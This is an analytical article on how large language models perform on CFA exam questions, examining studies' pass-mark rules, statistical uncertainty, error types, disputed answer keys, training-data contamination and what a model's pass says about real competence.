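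The CFA exam has no minimum score for any topic, and CFA Institute states that strong performance in one topic can offset weak performance in another. The score report marks 50% and 70% for each topic as a study guide, but the institute calls these levels "somewhat arbitrary". Ethics gets special treatment only when a candidate's total is near the passing score, where an "ethics adjustment" can move the total above or below it.

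### Where the researchers' pass marks come from

Callanan and colleagues based their passing criteria on candidates' reports on Reddit, citing the careers site eFinancialCareers. According to those reports, a Level I candidate who scores about 70% in most topics usually passes, and the June 2019 passing scores were about 62.8% at Level II and 57.4% at Level III. From this the team derived a rule with one condition for the whole exam and one for each topic, which later teams borrowed.

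| Study | Level I: overall / each topic | Level II: overall / each topic | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callanan and colleagues | 70% / 60% | 60% / 50% | Not tested |
| Yao and colleagues | 70% / 60% | 60% / 50% | 60% overall, 50% in each topic |
| Patel and colleagues | 70% / 60% | 60% / 50% | 63%, averaging multiple choice and essays |
| Shetty and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | 63% or 65%, averaging multiple choice and essays |

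The real exam does not set a condition for each topic. Yao and colleagues also applied the Level II rule to Level III without making a separate estimate. Shetty and colleagues give 63% in their introduction and conclusion but 65% in their results, citing the same web page for both.

That page, 300Hours' *CFA Passing Score*, is also the source of Patel and colleagues' 63%. The site has estimated passing scores since 2012 from results that its readers send in. Until 2018 candidates received one of three score bands for each topic, and the site looked for revealing cases, such as people who passed with poor bands or failed with good ones. It has since switched to a method it does not disclose. Its estimates for August 2024 were 69% at Levels I and II and about 60% at Level III, where it says its margin of error is larger because candidates who pass get no detailed results.

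The estimates also change over time. 300Hours' estimate of the Level I passing score rose from 63% in May 2024 to 69% in August. That could be due to a change in the exam's difficulty, or simply to a different group of readers sending in results.

Knowing the true passing percentage would be of limited help, because CFA Institute adjusts each passing score for the difficulty of a particular version of the real exam, and nobody has made that adjustment for the mock exams in these studies. A better method, which none of the four teams used, would be to have a panel of charterholders rate the mock questions, as in an Angoff workshop.

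### Verdicts that depend on the rule

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 57.4% on Level II without being shown worked examples or asked to reason. Callanan and colleagues classed the outcome as undetermined, saying that it had scored above 60% in six topics and between 50% and 60% in one, so only the overall score fell slightly short. But their own results put the other three of the ten topics below 50%: ethics at 43.8%, economics at 41.7% and portfolio management at 36.1%. GPT-4 therefore missed both the 50% minimum for each topic and the 60% minimum overall, with 101 of the 176 questions right when it needed 106.

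With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 108 right and passed. It scored exactly 50% in alternative investments, three questions out of six, so one more wrong answer there would have meant a fail. The pass also depends on rounding the pass mark to 60%. If the team had used the 62.8% it quotes for June 2019, GPT-4 would have needed 111 correct answers, and its best result with any prompt was 109.

Patel and colleagues reran GPT-4 on newer exams and report conflicting outcomes. They write in the text that it failed Level II in the earlier study and still fell short in their own zero-shot test, but their summary table lists it as passing in both studies. The scores explain part of the conflict. GPT-4 got 55.7% when asked only for the letter. When asked to reason first, it got 69.9% overall and at least 58% in every topic. The table probably records the better of the two results. They also write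 that step-by-step prompting left the pass or fail outcome unchanged, which is wrong for GPT-4 because its score rose above the 60% line.

At Level III, a few points' difference in the estimated line changes three verdicts. The overall scores below average the multiple-choice and essay halves.

| Model and source | Overall score | Line at 60% | Line at 63% | Line at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt (Patel and colleagues) | 62.0% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
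| GPT-4o, zero-shot prompt (Patel and colleagues) | 63.2% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Palmyra-fin, best prompts (Shetty and colleagues) | 63.4% | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The topic condition can also decide whether a model passes. In the test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o got 262 of 440 Level II questions right on its own, two short of the overall pass mark, and 266 with passages from the curriculum, two above it. With the passages, it got exactly half the derivatives questions and half the equities questions right, so one more mistake in either topic would have failed it. On the Level III multiple-choice questions, it scored 68.6% with the passages, enough to meet every overall pass mark in the table above, but failed because it got only 9 of 20 derivatives questions right.

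The newer reasoning models easily exceed all these overall passing marks. Among the six that Patel and colleagues tested, the lowest Level II score was 85.2%, 16 points above the highest recent estimate of the passing score. The lowest Level III average was about 73%, and the uncertainty in essay grading is too small to bring that below 65%. All six also scored above 300Hours' estimates of the 90th percentile of human candidates in August 2024, which were 84% at Level I and 80% at Level II.

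### What 60% means with three options

A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 60%, because one guess in three is right (0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6). By this correction, which was applied earlier to GPT-4's scores, the 70% threshold at Level I corresponds to knowing 55% of the answers, and the 50% threshold for a Level II topic to knowing 25%. If the model can always rule out one wrong option, half of its guesses succeed, and it can score 60% by knowing only 20% of the answers.

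Guessing does not make the comparison with people unfair. An Angoff panel estimates what a just-qualified candidate would actually score, and that candidate guesses too, so the actual passing score already allows for luck. Correcting for guessing matters when someone uses a pass to judge how much of the curriculum a model has mastered.

A model that knows nothing has almost no chance of passing a whole exam by luck. Guessing on 176 questions gives about 59 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the 106 needed to pass is more than seven standard deviations above that. The essays at Level III have no comparable baseline score from guessing.

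### Two questions' difference

At Level II, GPT-5 answered 166 of 176 questions correctly (94.3%) and Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 164 (93.2%). By the formula used earlier for Level I, the standard error (the typical chance variation) of a score near 94% is about 1.8 percentage points, or roughly three questions, which is larger than GPT-5's two-question lead.

Since both models answered the same questions, a fairer comparison would look only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. GPT-5 missed ten questions and Gemini 3.0 Pro missed twelve. The evidence that GPT-5 is better would be strongest if Gemini also missed all ten of GPT-5's misses, leaving two questions that only GPT-5 got right. Even then, if a coin toss had decided which model got each of those two right, GPT-5 would have gotten both a quarter of the time.

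Because questions share vignettes, the true standard error is larger than 1.8 points. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per vignette and ρ is the correlation between answers within a vignette. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the standard error rises to 2.3 points. With ρ = 1, where a model gets all four right or all four wrong, it doubles to 3.6. Patel and colleagues list errors by topic and not by vignette, so ρ can't be estimated from their results.

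Scores near the pass mark are even less certain, since the standard error is largest for scores near 50%. A score of 60% on 176 questions has a standard error of 3.7 points before any correction for vignettes. GPT-4's 61.4% in 2023 was only 1.4 points above the pass mark, so it could easily have failed a different set of equally hard questions.

### Ten small exams inside one

A rule that sets a minimum score for each topic turns one exam into ten much smaller ones. In the Level II set that Patel and colleagues used, five of the ten topics have only 12 questions each, from three vignettes. One question is worth more than eight percentage points of the topic score, and misreading one vignette can lower that score by 33 points.

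If the questions are independent, a model whose true accuracy is 70% in every topic would miss the overall line of 60% well under 1% of the time. But it would score below 50% in any given 12-question topic about 4% of the time, and in at least one of the ten topics about 23% of the time. The rule can also pass a model that is only guessing in a topic, since guessing every answer in a 12-question topic would reach 50% about 18% of the time.

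Real exams have even fewer questions per topic. Level II has 80 scored questions, so a topic weighted 5 to 10% gets four to eight. CFA Institute's score reports show a wider confidence interval for each topic than for the whole exam, and CFA Institute attributes this partly to the smaller number of questions.

Two of the leading models nearly failed because of the topic rule. With step-by-step prompting, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each scored about 86% overall but got only 13 of the 24 Level II ethics questions right, one more than the minimum. If 13 in 24 is their true accuracy, each model would fall below the minimum on about 27% of new sets of 24 ethics questions. In the real exam, a weak ethics score affects the result only for candidates close to the passing score, and 86% is probably too high for it to matter.

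## Which questions do the best models still get wrong, and why?

The leading models now seldom lose marks through arithmetic. Their errors cluster in ethics at Levels I and II and in performance measurement at Level III. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, almost failed Level II because of their ethics scores. In some of the published examples, the answer key is as doubtful as the model's answer.

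### Four kinds of error

Callanan and colleagues sorted wrong answers into four types, which Yao and colleagues later adopted. The examples use the Corran Tools question worked earlier, where the right answer is C, $32.93 a share.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model lacks a fact or uses the wrong formula | It leaves net borrowing out of free cash flow to equity |
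| Reasoning | The model knows the material but misreads the case or adds something to it | It takes the latest year's cash flow for next year's forecast |
| Calculation | The formula is right and the sum is wrong | It divides 98.8 by 0.06 and gets 1,467 instead of 1,647 |
| Inconsistency | The working is right and the chosen letter is wrong | It works out $32.93 and answers B |

To classify an error, someone has to read the model's explanation and find where it goes wrong. The types can be hard to tell apart. A model that uses the wrong formula may not know the right one, or it may have misunderstood what it had to work out. Neither team reports how often two people classifying the same answers would agree.

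Callanan and colleagues sorted wrong answers by type of error, but only those that had been right before step-by-step prompting. Their percentages imply just 58 such answers at Level I for ChatGPT, 17% of them calculation errors, and 28 for GPT-4, 29% of them calculation errors. Yao and colleagues sorted all 765 wrong answers from their runs with curriculum passages in the prompt.

| Model | Wrong answers | Knowledge | Reasoning | Calculation | Inconsistency |
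|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 428 | 165 (39%) | 101 (24%) | 51 (12%) | 111 (26%) |
| o3-mini | 225 | 124 (55%) | 91 (40%) | 7 (3%) | 3 (1%) |
| o1 | 112 | 68 (61%) | 36 (32%) | 5 (4%) | 3 (3%) |

Knowledge errors made up 46.7% of mistakes across all models and all three levels, according to the counts in Yao and colleagues' paper. The paper gives the share across all models as 61.68%, but that figure covers only Levels II and III (264 of 428 mistakes). At Level I, reasoning errors outnumber knowledge errors by 142 to 93. The models were given curriculum passages, so a knowledge error here means that either the search missed the relevant rule or the model had the rule and still got it wrong.

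GPT-4o's 111 inconsistency errors probably came largely from the prompt, which told the models to give the answer letter before the explanation. GPT-4o had to choose a letter before working through the problem, so its letter could contradict a correct explanation. o1 and o3-mini, which reason before they reply, made only six such errors between them.

### Arithmetic matters less than it did

GPT-4o's worst result may also be largely due to giving the answer letter before the explanation. Without the curriculum, it got 44.7% of the calculation questions right (167 of 374), compared with 79.5% of the conceptual ones. After correcting for guessing, it could solve only about one in six of the calculation questions. When Patel and colleagues had GPT-4o reason before answering, it got all 43 of their Level I questions on quantitative methods right, although only about 40% of those involve a calculation.

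The two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, did better on calculation questions than on conceptual ones. o1 got 92.5% of the calculation questions and 90.6% of the conceptual questions right, and o3-mini got 88.5% and 81.3%. Yao and colleagues write that all the models found conceptual questions easier, but by their own counts that is true only of GPT-4o. o1's two-point gap could be chance, but o3-mini's seven-point gap is too large for that. The calculation questions were also harder in one respect, since only 43% of them came from Level I, where scores were highest, compared with 62% of the conceptual ones.

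A model can miss a calculation question without making a calculation error. When given curriculum passages, GPT-4o missed 218 of these questions, but the team classed only 51 of its errors as calculation errors. It must have missed most of the questions by using the wrong formula, misreading the case or choosing an answer too early.

Mahfouz and colleagues found a similar difference between weaker and stronger models in 2024. They took the questions that GPT-4o got right on all five attempts and examined other models' errors on them. LLaMA 3 70B often made simple arithmetic errors, and sometimes appeared to pick an option at random and present it as the result of its equation. Claude 3 Opus made fewer errors on these questions, and more of them came from choosing the wrong formula or stopping a step early.

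Dai and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on complete CFA-style questions, and complex calculation was the hardest of six question types for all of them. GPT-5.1-mini scored 75% on complex calculation and 79% to 83% on the other types. The size of that gap is uncertain because many of the published percentages don't correspond to a whole number of questions. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), which followed models from April 2025 to January 2026, found that their arithmetic had improved but they still had problems with computation and financial interpretation. It also warns that a fluent explanation can hide a wrong number.

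Difficult wording made almost no difference to whether the models answered correctly. Yao and colleagues computed the Flesch Reading Ease of every question, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word. A score near 100 means very easy prose, and one below 0 means very confusing prose. Most CFA questions score between 30 and 60, roughly undergraduate level. The questions the models got right had nearly the same median score as those they got wrong.

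The Flesch score measures how readable a question is, but not how many facts a solver has to combine. Dai and colleagues found that a question's difficulty for models correlated more strongly with the density of information to be combined (0.78) than with the frequency of numbers (0.52) or question length (0.43).

### Ethics and performance measurement

The table shows how many questions each model missed in selected topics when Patel and colleagues asked it to reason first. It includes GPT-4, from 2023, for comparison.

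| Level and topic | Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, quantitative methods | 43 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I, ethics | 81 | 24 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| II, ethics | 24 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| III, ethics | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| III, performance measurement | 12 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

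Ethics makes up 15% of the Level I questions but accounts for 36% of the six reasoning models' errors there. At Level II, it makes up 14% of the questions and at least 38% of the errors. The exact share is unclear because the published topic counts leave 12 of the 107 Level II errors unassigned. The best four models missed 17% to 21% of the Level II ethics questions.

Models have also improved less in ethics than elsewhere at Level II. GPT-5 made about a quarter as many errors as GPT-4 over the whole exam set, but it missed four ethics questions to GPT-4's six. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse in ethics than GPT-4. With so few questions, a difference of one or two means little, but a similar pattern appears in the larger set that Yao and colleagues used. On that set, o3-mini scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o on Level II as a whole but lower in ethics, with 58.3% against 70.0% on 60 questions.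 o1 scored 88.3% in ethics, so the weakness isn't common to all reasoning models.

One likely reason is that ethics answers are hard to check. In a calculation, a result that matches none of the options reveals an error. In an ethics question, the options are typically that nobody broke the rules, that one person did, or that both did, so even faulty reasoning leads to one of them. Giving the models passages from the curriculum didn't help much. On Level II ethics, o3-mini's score stayed at 58.3% and o1's fell to 85.0%.

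These scores don't support Yao and colleagues' suggestion to financial firms that advanced models could reliably monitor compliance and interpret regulations. The suggestion rests on ethics scores above 93%, which are from Level I. Those Level I scores also look wrong, since no whole number of correct answers out of 135 ethics questions gives 98.28% or 93.10%.

Compliance officers deal with cases, so Levels II and III are the better guide to how a model would do their work. o3-mini got 25 of the 60 ethics questions wrong at Level II and 16 of 42 at Level III. The team recommends human oversight for all consequential decisions. A firm would also want to know whether a model mostly raises false alarms or misses breaches, because the consequences are very different. Neither study breaks down its ethics errors that way.

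Performance measurement, which covers how to judge a manager's returns, was the weakest topic at Level III. The six reasoning models got 41 of 72 answers wrong, or 57%, while random guessing would get about 67% wrong. The 12 questions probably come from only three cases, so one confusing case could explain much of the high error rate. GPT-4 missed only four of the questions and GPT-5 missed nine, which is strange because the newer model should have done better if the questions simply demanded more skill.

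Patel and colleagues print one of these questions, and on that one the mistake does look like GPT-5's own. A specialist is checking whether a benchmark suits an account that may buy securities but not bet against them. GPT-5 picked out two warning signs: the benchmark had been much riskier than the account over the past month, and the account held less than the benchmark's weight in most securities. According to the key, only the second indicates a poor benchmark, because an active manager's risk can be expected to move above and below the benchmark's. One month of data is too little to show a lasting difference in risk.

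### The Modigliani–Miller question

Another of GPT-5's errors is a Level I question on a theorem that Modigliani and Miller (1958) published in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*. In Miller's *The Modigliani-Miller Propositions After Thirty Years* (1988), Proposition I is that a firm's value does not depend on its capital structure, meaning its mix of debt and shares. The candidate has to choose the most accurate statement according to Proposition I without taxes:

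- A) A company can create value by changing its capital structure.
- B) Any increase in the cost of equity must exactly offset the use of more low-cost debt.
- C) Shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases, to make up for the added risk.

Statement A contradicts the proposition. GPT-5 chose B, and the key is C.

Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose that shareholders require a 10% return from a company with no debt, and that the company can borrow at 5%. If it replaces half its shares with debt, its average cost of capital stays at 10% only if shareholders now require 15%, since 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10. The general formula, known as Proposition II, is

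r_e = r_0 + (r_0 − r_d) × D/E

where r_e is the cost of equity, r_0 the cost of capital without debt, r_d the cost of debt, and D/E the ratio of debt to equity. With equal amounts of debt and equity, it gives 10 + (10 − 5) × 1 = 15.

If shareholders required only 13%, statement C would still be true, because 13% is more than 10%. But the average cost of capital would fall to 9%, and borrowing alone would raise the value of a company earning $10 million a year forever from $100 million to $111 million. Proposition I says this can't happen. Statement B is closer to the proposition because, unlike C, it excludes this case.

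GPT-5 rejected C on the ground that it belongs to Proposition II. That argument is weaker, because AnalystPrep's *Modigliani-Miller Capital Structure Propositions* lists both the rising cost of equity and the exact offset under Proposition II. The best defence of the key is that "any increase" in B is too broad, because the cost of equity can also rise when the business itself becomes riskier, without offsetting anything. The explanation printed with the key instead attributes the higher return to a greater chance of bankruptcy. But the formula gives the same rise when the debt is perfectly safe, because fixed interest payments make what is left for shareholders more variable.

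Patel and colleagues classify GPT-5's answer as a misapplied concept and say the model picked the wrong focus, but the answer seems at least as good as the official one. None of their four error types fits, because all four apply only when the official answer is right.

### The analyst who sold his own model

The second disputed case is the Level II ethics question described earlier, about the airline analyst, Bali, and the portfolio model that he and his supervisor sold. Before the sale, they showed the model to their firm's research director, who said it didn't meet the firm's needs. They then presented it to a pension asset manager, accepted an offer of money for it and told their employer. GPT-5 answered that both had broken CFA Institute's standards because they needed their employer's written consent before accepting the money. According to the key, neither had, because Standard IV(A),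 on loyalty to employers, allows outside work if the employee notifies the employer of its nature, duration and pay.

The answer key leaves out part of the rule. Under CFA Institute's *Standard IV(A) Loyalty* (2024), members who plan independent work for pay must notify their employer of the details and wait for its consent to all the terms before providing any services. *Standard IV(B) Additional Compensation Arrangements* (2024) requires written consent from all parties before a member accepts pay that might reasonably be expected to conflict with the employer's interest. In the printed case, Bali and his supervisor disclosed the sale only after accepting the offer, and nobody at the firm gave consent.

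The key's answer can still be defended on different grounds. Selling a finished tool once is arguably not an independent business or a service, so the consent rule in IV(A) may not apply. The firm had also turned the tool down, which makes a conflict with its interests less likely. Without such a conflict, IV(B) doesn't apply either. GPT-5's answer relies on a conflict but doesn't explain what it would be. The printed case may also be shortened, since the detail that the two men worked on their own time appears only in the key.

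Charterholders could reasonably disagree about this question, and GPT-5 gave the more cautious answer. A compliance department would probably prefer an adviser who tells staff to ask for consent first.

### How common are disputed keys?

The essay questions have the same problem. In one that Patel and colleagues print, the candidate must say whether higher inflation is positive, neutral or negative for shares, and justify the answer. The reference answer is "neutral", provided inflation stays within its expected range, and it adds that the effect depends on whether companies can pass higher costs on to customers. But the case describes inflation as strong, probably understated and likely to last two or three years, which a reader could well take to be outside that range. GPT-5 answered "negative", except for companies with exceptional pricing power, and o4-mini graded the answer zero out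 of four.

An informed reader could dispute the key or reference answer for four of the five GPT-5 errors that the team prints, including the carried-interest question discussed earlier. The team chose these examples to illustrate flaws in GPT-5's logic, so they are weak evidence of how many of its other errors have disputable answers. GPT-5 missed 64 multiple-choice questions across the three levels, and a few charterholders could review all of them in a day or two. It would be most useful to start with the questions on which several leading models chose the same "wrong" option.

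## Could the models have seen the questions before?

The models may have seen some of the questions. Preparation companies sell mock exams to anyone who pays, and outsiders don't know exactly what text a leading model learned from. But leaked questions probably don't explain the best scores, because most of an exam would have to have leaked.

### What counts as having seen a question

A model that answers the Corran Tools question correctly may have learned the free cash flow formula from textbooks, as candidates do, which is what the exam is meant to test. It may also have read many practice questions that list net income, capital spending and borrowing and ask for the value of a share. Candidates drill such questions too, so this is fair preparation, but it makes the score a poorer guide to how the model would value a company from messier material. Or the model may have read this exact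 question and its answer, in which case answering "$32.93" shows only that it memorized the answer.

Contamination means that the training data contain test questions or close copies of them, though "close copy" has no precise definition. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of how well models apply the methods of expert investors, borrows a classification from Dong and colleagues (2024) that distinguishes word-for-word overlap, paraphrase, and structural overlap, where a training item has the same form as a test item. Even structural overlap raised scores by 3 to 8 percentage points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and HumanEval, a programming test. For CFA questions, such an effect is hard to call cheating, since the real exam also reuses familiar forms.

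### Where the questions come from

According to Shetty and colleagues, official Level III questions from after 2018 are not public, and older ones would make a poor test because they have had years to circulate. The five main studies therefore used the mock exams listed below. Mahfouz and colleagues used a set that Patel and colleagues date to 2024, although it covers the 2023 curriculum.

| Study | Level I | Level II | Level III |
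|---|---|---|---|
| Callanan and colleagues | AnalystPrep, 2023 | AnalystPrep, 2023 | – |
| Mahfouz and colleagues | AnalystPrep, 2024 | AnalystPrep, 2024 | AnalystPrep, 2024 |
| Shetty and colleagues | – | – | AnalystPrep, with the 2025 pathways |
| Yao and colleagues | CFA Institute, 2024 | CFA Institute, 2025 | CFA Institute, 2022–2024 |
| Patel and colleagues | CFA Institute, 2024 | CFA Institute, 2025 | AnalystPrep, 2025 |

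Shetty and colleagues argue that the paywall greatly reduces the chance of contamination. That is reasonable, since the programs that collect training data normally can't read pages shown only to customers. But AnalystPrep has had more than 100,000 candidates, and any of them can post a question on a forum. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases or discussions of their questions may have reached public training data.

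The studies themselves could also expose later models to the questions and answers. Every test sends the questions to the models. When an LLM judge marks the essays, the testers also send it the marking guide and usually the reference answer. All three judges so far were OpenAI models. Whether that material ends up in training depends on the company's terms. Patel and colleagues also print five questions with their official answers, including the Modigliani–Miller question and the case of the analyst who sold his own model. Any later model could learn those answers from the paper.

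Some developers have deliberately trained models on mock exams. The technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank trained *THaLLE* (2024), a pair of small finance models, on about 9,400 mock questions from 80 exams dated 2009 to 2019.

Callanan and colleagues tested for memorisation using a method from Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in which the tester shows a model part of a dataset entry and asks it to fill in the rest. A model that can finish a vignette word for word has almost certainly seen it, but a failed test is inconclusive, because the model may have seen a paraphrase or memorised the answer without being able to recite the question. Callanan and colleagues describe the test in one sentence and report no figures, so a reader can't tell how close either model came to completing a question.

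### The cost of keeping questions secret

Other researchers can't repeat a test if its questions are secret. Callanan and colleagues offer their code on request but have not published their questions. Shetty and colleagues put their code online, but anyone running it on the same exam has to get the questions from AnalystPrep. Yao and colleagues and Patel and colleagues took their Level I and II questions from the same publisher and the same years, so the two sets may well share questions, but outsiders can't check.

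Using different question sets also adds to the spread in scores noted earlier for GPT-4o. ChatGPT, for instance, scored 66.5% at Level I in *Financial Knowledge Large Language Model* and 58.8% in the study by Callanan and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues released 5,110 of their 10,198 questions and kept the other 5,088 hidden for a leaderboard, which they plan to refresh every quarter. Other researchers can study the released questions, and the hidden ones help show whether a model scores well only because it was trained on the released ones. But the hidden questions also come from preparation materials, so a model's training data may already include them.

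Among questions with their full context, all 17 models scored higher on the released half than on the hidden half, by 2.2 points on average. The release can't have caused this gap, because the models answered the questions before it. A likelier cause is the mix of questions, since Level I makes up 61% of the released half and 33% of the hidden one. The gap is most useful as a baseline for models trained after August 2026. If their gap is much wider, they have probably learned from the released questions.

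### Practice questions as training data

Public sets of CFA-style questions existed earlier. Flare CFA has 1,032 questions from Levels I and II, the same number that Nitarach and colleagues used to test small models. *THaLLE* compares scores on Flare CFA with those on two private sets of mock questions, dated 2020 and 2024. The table gives the percentage correct for some of the models when prompted to answer without reasoning first.

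| Model | 2020 mocks (887 questions) | 2024 mocks (360 questions) | Flare CFA (1,032 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 80.6 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.8 | 64.4 | 78.3 |
| ChatGPT | 54.6 | 50.3 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.2 | 52.2 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on 2009–2019 mocks | 57.5 | 55.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 57.4 | 55.8 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, trained on 2009–2019 mocks | 66.8 | 65.0 | 71.7 |

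All eight models without this training scored higher on the public set, by an average of about nine points over the 2020 mocks and ten over the 2024 mocks. Either contamination or easier questions would produce this pattern, and these scores can't distinguish between them. Flare CFA scores are therefore a weak basis for comparison with the paywalled studies.

Training on old mocks raised Qwen2's score by nine points on both private sets but by only 3.4 on the public Flare CFA set. Qwen2 may have partly learned patterns specific to the mock exams, or it may have already seen some of the public questions and had less to gain. Llama 3 gained about three points on the private sets and two on the public one. The trained Qwen2 reached 65.0% on the 2024 mocks, exactly the developers' estimated pass mark, so its pass there depended on that training.

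The training worked only when the examples included the reasoning. When the developers used questions with only the correct answer, the models scored lower than before training, so memorising answer letters evidently doesn't help with new questions.

Hayrapetyan and colleagues' test questions may also overlap with their training data. Part of that data came from CFA preparation books, and 227 of the 778 test questions are CFA-style items from a benchmark that drew on public websites and teaching materials. Their best method gained only 2.8 points, so any overlap probably had a small effect.

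### Checks that don't need the training data

The simplest check is to use questions written after a model's training ended. The GPT-4 version from June 2023 can't have seen the 2024 and 2025 exams that Patel and colleagues gave it, unless the publisher had reused older questions. It could have seen the 2023 exams in the earlier study. Yet its letter-only scores on the two sets differed by less than two points at each level. If it had memorised many of the older questions, it should have done clearly better on them.

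The *THaLLE* scores allow the same comparison. The 2020 mock exams had four more years to leak than the 2024 ones, but the eight untrained models averaged only 1.2 points higher on them. For a single model, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about three points. Neither comparison includes the reasoning models with the highest scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro came out after the 2024 and 2025 practice material, so their release dates don't rule out that they had seen the questions.

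Another check is to change the question. In the Corran Tools case, suppose the company repays a net $20 million instead of borrowing it. Free cash flow to equity falls from $95 million to $55 million, and the share value becomes 55 × 1.04 / 0.06 / 50 = $19.07. The two mistakes described earlier now give $18.33 and $26.00. With the options in ascending order, the right answer moves from C to B, so a model that repeats the memorized letter or amount gets it wrong.

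Changing the numbers in a question but keeping the right answer under the same letter would not catch a model that remembers only the letter. Shuffling the options helps, because a remembered letter stays right in only two of the six possible orders. But a model that prefers one position could also do worse after a shuffle, even if it had never seen the question. Among the 188 questions that all 17 models missed in Lin and colleagues' study, the right answer was A in 44.7% of cases, against 29.9% in the whole set, while the models most often chose B. Lin and colleagues plan to add shuffled versions.

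Testers can also remove the answer options and ask for the figure, which prevents both guessing and matching a remembered letter. This works well for calculations, but many conceptual questions ask which of three statements is most accurate and can't be answered without the statements.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a private graduate economics exam with a published design. It controls for contamination by giving the models every altered version of each task and comparing their scores across versions. Prior exposure might raise the score on all versions of a task, but the difference between versions still shows the effect of the change. This measures how sensitive a model is to alterations, not how much of its original score came from memory.

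Another way to check is to remove information from the questions. Dai and colleagues deleted essential facts from exam-style questions and found that performance fell consistently, and that general-purpose models tended to guess when no answer was justified. A model that still gives the original answer may remember the question, but it may also be filling the gap with a standard assumption.

Lin and colleagues' 10,198 questions include 2,573 that lack their full context, which makes them an unintended test of whether models had seen the questions before. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 8,698 of all the questions correctly. Even if it got all 7,625 complete questions right, it must have answered at least 1,073 of the incomplete ones correctly, or 42%. Guessing would get at most a third right. Lin and colleagues list prior exposure as one possible reason for these correct answers, along with clues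 in the remaining text and luck. Their labelling program also wrongly marked some complete questions as incomplete, 2 out of 25 in a check, so the above-chance score is only weak evidence of memory.

### How many questions would have to have leaked?

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the questions, always gets those right, and answers the rest with accuracy p. Its score is then s = c + (1 − c)p, so p = (s − c)/(1 − c). GPT-5 scored 94.3% at Level II. If it had memorised a fifth of the exam, its accuracy on the rest would be (0.943 − 0.2)/0.8, or 92.9%. GPT-4 scored 69.9% at best. For GPT-5 to be no better than that on the questions it hadn't memorised, it would need to have memorised 81% of the exam. The calculation assumes that the leaked questions were no harder than the others.

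Leaks matter much more for rankings. GPT-5 led Gemini 3.0 Pro by two questions at Level II, so a couple of questions leaked on forums could have decided which model came first.

GPT-5's errors are also some evidence against wholesale memorisation. A model that had memorised the official answers would reproduce the doubtful ones too, yet GPT-5's answers differed from the key on both the Modigliani–Miller question and the ethics case. The 36 wrong answer keys that Lin and colleagues corrected could provide a similar test. A model that often gives the old, wrong answers has probably been trained on the source material, although it may also be making common mistakes.

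### New curricula and old answer keys

Patel and colleagues chose recent exams partly because older ones are more likely to be in the models' training data. Curriculum revisions also reduce this risk, since questions on new material can't have circulated before the material existed. The 2024 changes described earlier also affected fixed income, and the 2025 pathways changed about a third of Level III.

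Revisions also make some old answer keys wrong. A hypothetical question might ask which subject has no standard of its own under "Professionalism" in CFA Institute's code: A) knowledge of the law, B) misrepresentation or C) competence. The answer was C until 2024, when the institute added a standard on competence, and the question now has no right answer. A model with up-to-date knowledge can therefore lose marks on an old exam. Memorising old answer keys can also lead a model to answer questions on a new exam wrongly.

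The Level III exams that Yao and colleagues used predate the pathways, so their 220 questions represent a version of the exam that candidates can no longer take. Some runs gave the models reference texts from the matching edition of the curriculum. In the others, the models relied only on their training, which may have reflected a different edition.

Most of the exam changes more slowly than its syllabus suggests. In *THaLLE*, training on questions from 2009 to 2019 raised Qwen2's score by 9.4 points on the 2020 mock exams and by 9.2 points on the 2024 ones, though even the newest training questions were five years old by 2024.

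## Why might a pass say less about a model than about a person?

When an applicant has passed the CFA exams, an employer can reasonably assume that she has studied hard for years, understands what a client is asking for and notices when a figure makes no sense. A model's pass is about as good evidence of exam knowledge as a person's, but much weaker evidence of these other qualities, because the employer's assumptions about them come from what he knows about people.

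### From answers to good work

In educational measurement, validity is the extent to which evidence supports a conclusion or decision based on a test score. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that researchers should validate a particular interpretation or use of test scores, not the test itself, and that more ambitious claims need more support. Some theorists still treat validity as a property of the test, but Kane's view is more useful here because people draw very different conclusions from the same CFA score.

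Kane writes out the inferences that lead from a test taker's answers to the final decision, and then judges how plausible each one is. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to his framework for medical educators, advises collecting evidence mainly on the most doubtful assumptions. Suppose a bank wants GPT-5 to draft company valuations because it got 166 of 176 Level II questions right. The bank is relying on four inferences:

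1. **Scoring.** The answers were right, so 94.3% is a fair score.
2. **Generalisation.** GPT-5 would do about as well on other questions from the Level II curriculum.
3. **Extrapolation.** Knowing the curriculum this well makes it competent to value a company at work, where nobody supplies the growth rate or three possible answers.
4. **Implications.** Its valuations will be good enough for the bank to use.

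The scoring and generalisation inferences hold fairly well for the best models. A few answer keys are doubtful and some questions may have leaked, but these models have scored above 90% at Level II on different question sets. Generalisation is weaker for single topics, since Grok 4 scored 86% at Level II but got barely half of the ethics questions right. Extrapolation is the most doubtful inference, and is much safer for people than for models.

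### What a person brings to the exam

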